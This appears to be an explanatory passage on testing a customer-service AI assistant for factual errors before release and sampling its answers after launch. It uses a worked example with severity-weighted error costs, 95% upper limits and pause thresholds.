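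Whole conversations are harder to reuse than single questions because the user's later messages respond to the old system's answers. If the new system answers the first message differently, the second may no longer make sense. The tester can keep the old system's answers and mark only the new system's reply to the last message, but then the new system is replying to a conversation that contains the old system's errors. A simulated user, as in HalluHard, avoids this but asks less realistic questions. A small pilot with real users keeps the questions realistic and leaves out the old system's errors.

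Before a first release, emails and call notes are the closest substitute for chat logs. People may still ask a chatbot things they would never have phoned about, and their questions may get harder as they come to trust it. HalluHard, Humanity's First Exam and Full Fact's report don't compare a score from before release with a count of errors afterwards, so an organisation has to find out for its own system how well a test predicts those errors.

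### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a maker of household appliances wants to release an assistant that will answer 40,000 questions a month. Before testing, the company sets two conditions for release: errors must cost less than $50,000 a month, and fewer than five errors a month may be serious. To allow for chance, it applies both conditions to the 95% upper limits of the error rates instead of the observed rates.

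Experts mark the assistant's answers to 1,500 randomly chosen customer questions and sort the errors by severity:

| Severity | Example | Errors found | Upper limit | Errors a month at that limit | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong opening hours | 33 | 2.9% | 1,160 | $5 | $5,800 |
| Moderate | Wrong refund terms | 12 | 1.3% | 520 | $60 | $31,200 |
| Serious | Dangerous advice about wiring | 0 | 0.2% | 80 | $2,000 | $160,000 |

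At the observed rates, errors would cost $23,600 a month, and the assistant would seem safe to release. At the upper limits, they would cost $197,000 a month. Nearly all of the difference comes from serious errors. The experts found none in 1,500 answers, but with a sample of that size the company can't rule out 80 a month.

To lower that limit faster than marking more random answers would, the company collects 1,500 past questions about electrical or gas safety and has experts mark the answers. About 4% of customers' questions, or 1,600 a month, concern safety, so the random sample contained only about 60 of them. If the experts find no serious errors, the upper limit is 0.2% of safety questions, or 3.2 errors a month. These would cost $6,400, bringing the total to $43,400, and the assistant would meet both conditions.

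A single serious error among the 1,500 safety answers would have raised the limit to 5.1 a month, and the company would have had to delay the release. It could then have had the assistant pass safety questions to staff. The calculation also assumes that dangerous advice comes up only in answers to safety questions. An assistant might include it in an answer about cleaning an oven, so the company should define the class broadly.

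Adding the separate upper limits usually overstates the total cost, because the rates are unlikely to all be that high at once, but this is a reasonable bias for a release decision. If a language model rather than an expert marks the answers, the limits must also allow for its marking errors. An organisation that doesn't want to put a price on an injury can rely on the cap on serious errors alone.

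It also helps to have experts mark some of the staff's answers without knowing who wrote them. If staff give wrong refund terms in 2% of their answers, an assistant whose error rate has an upper limit of 1.3% would be an improvement.

### Sampling after launch

The upper limits account for chance in the selection of test questions, but not for users asking different questions after launch, so it is safer to start with a small share of users. The appliance company could offer the assistant to a tenth of its customers in the first month, which would produce about 4,000 answers. Experts would mark a random sample of 400, plus all of the roughly 160 answers about safety.

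In the test, 45 of 1,500 answers contained an error, or 3%, so the experts should expect about 12 errors in the 400. The company might decide to pause the release if they find 19 or more. If the true rate is still 3%, they will find that many by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once every two and a half years. If the rate has doubled to 6%, the chance of a pause in any one month is nearly 90%. Any serious error should lead to an immediate review, whatever the total.

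Complaints can't replace the random sample, because users often don't notice that an answer is false. Public counts of errors can't replace it either. By June 2026, a legal tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. In one case, the sanctions exceeded $110,000. But calculating an error rate from this count would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and the increase could come from wider use or closer checking as well as from worse answers.

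The company can also use the marked live answers to check its test. With 1,500 test answers and 400 live ones, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the first comparison will reveal only a large gap. If the company records both error rates for every release, it will gradually learn whether its test tends to understate errors in use, and how much to tighten the conditions for the next release.
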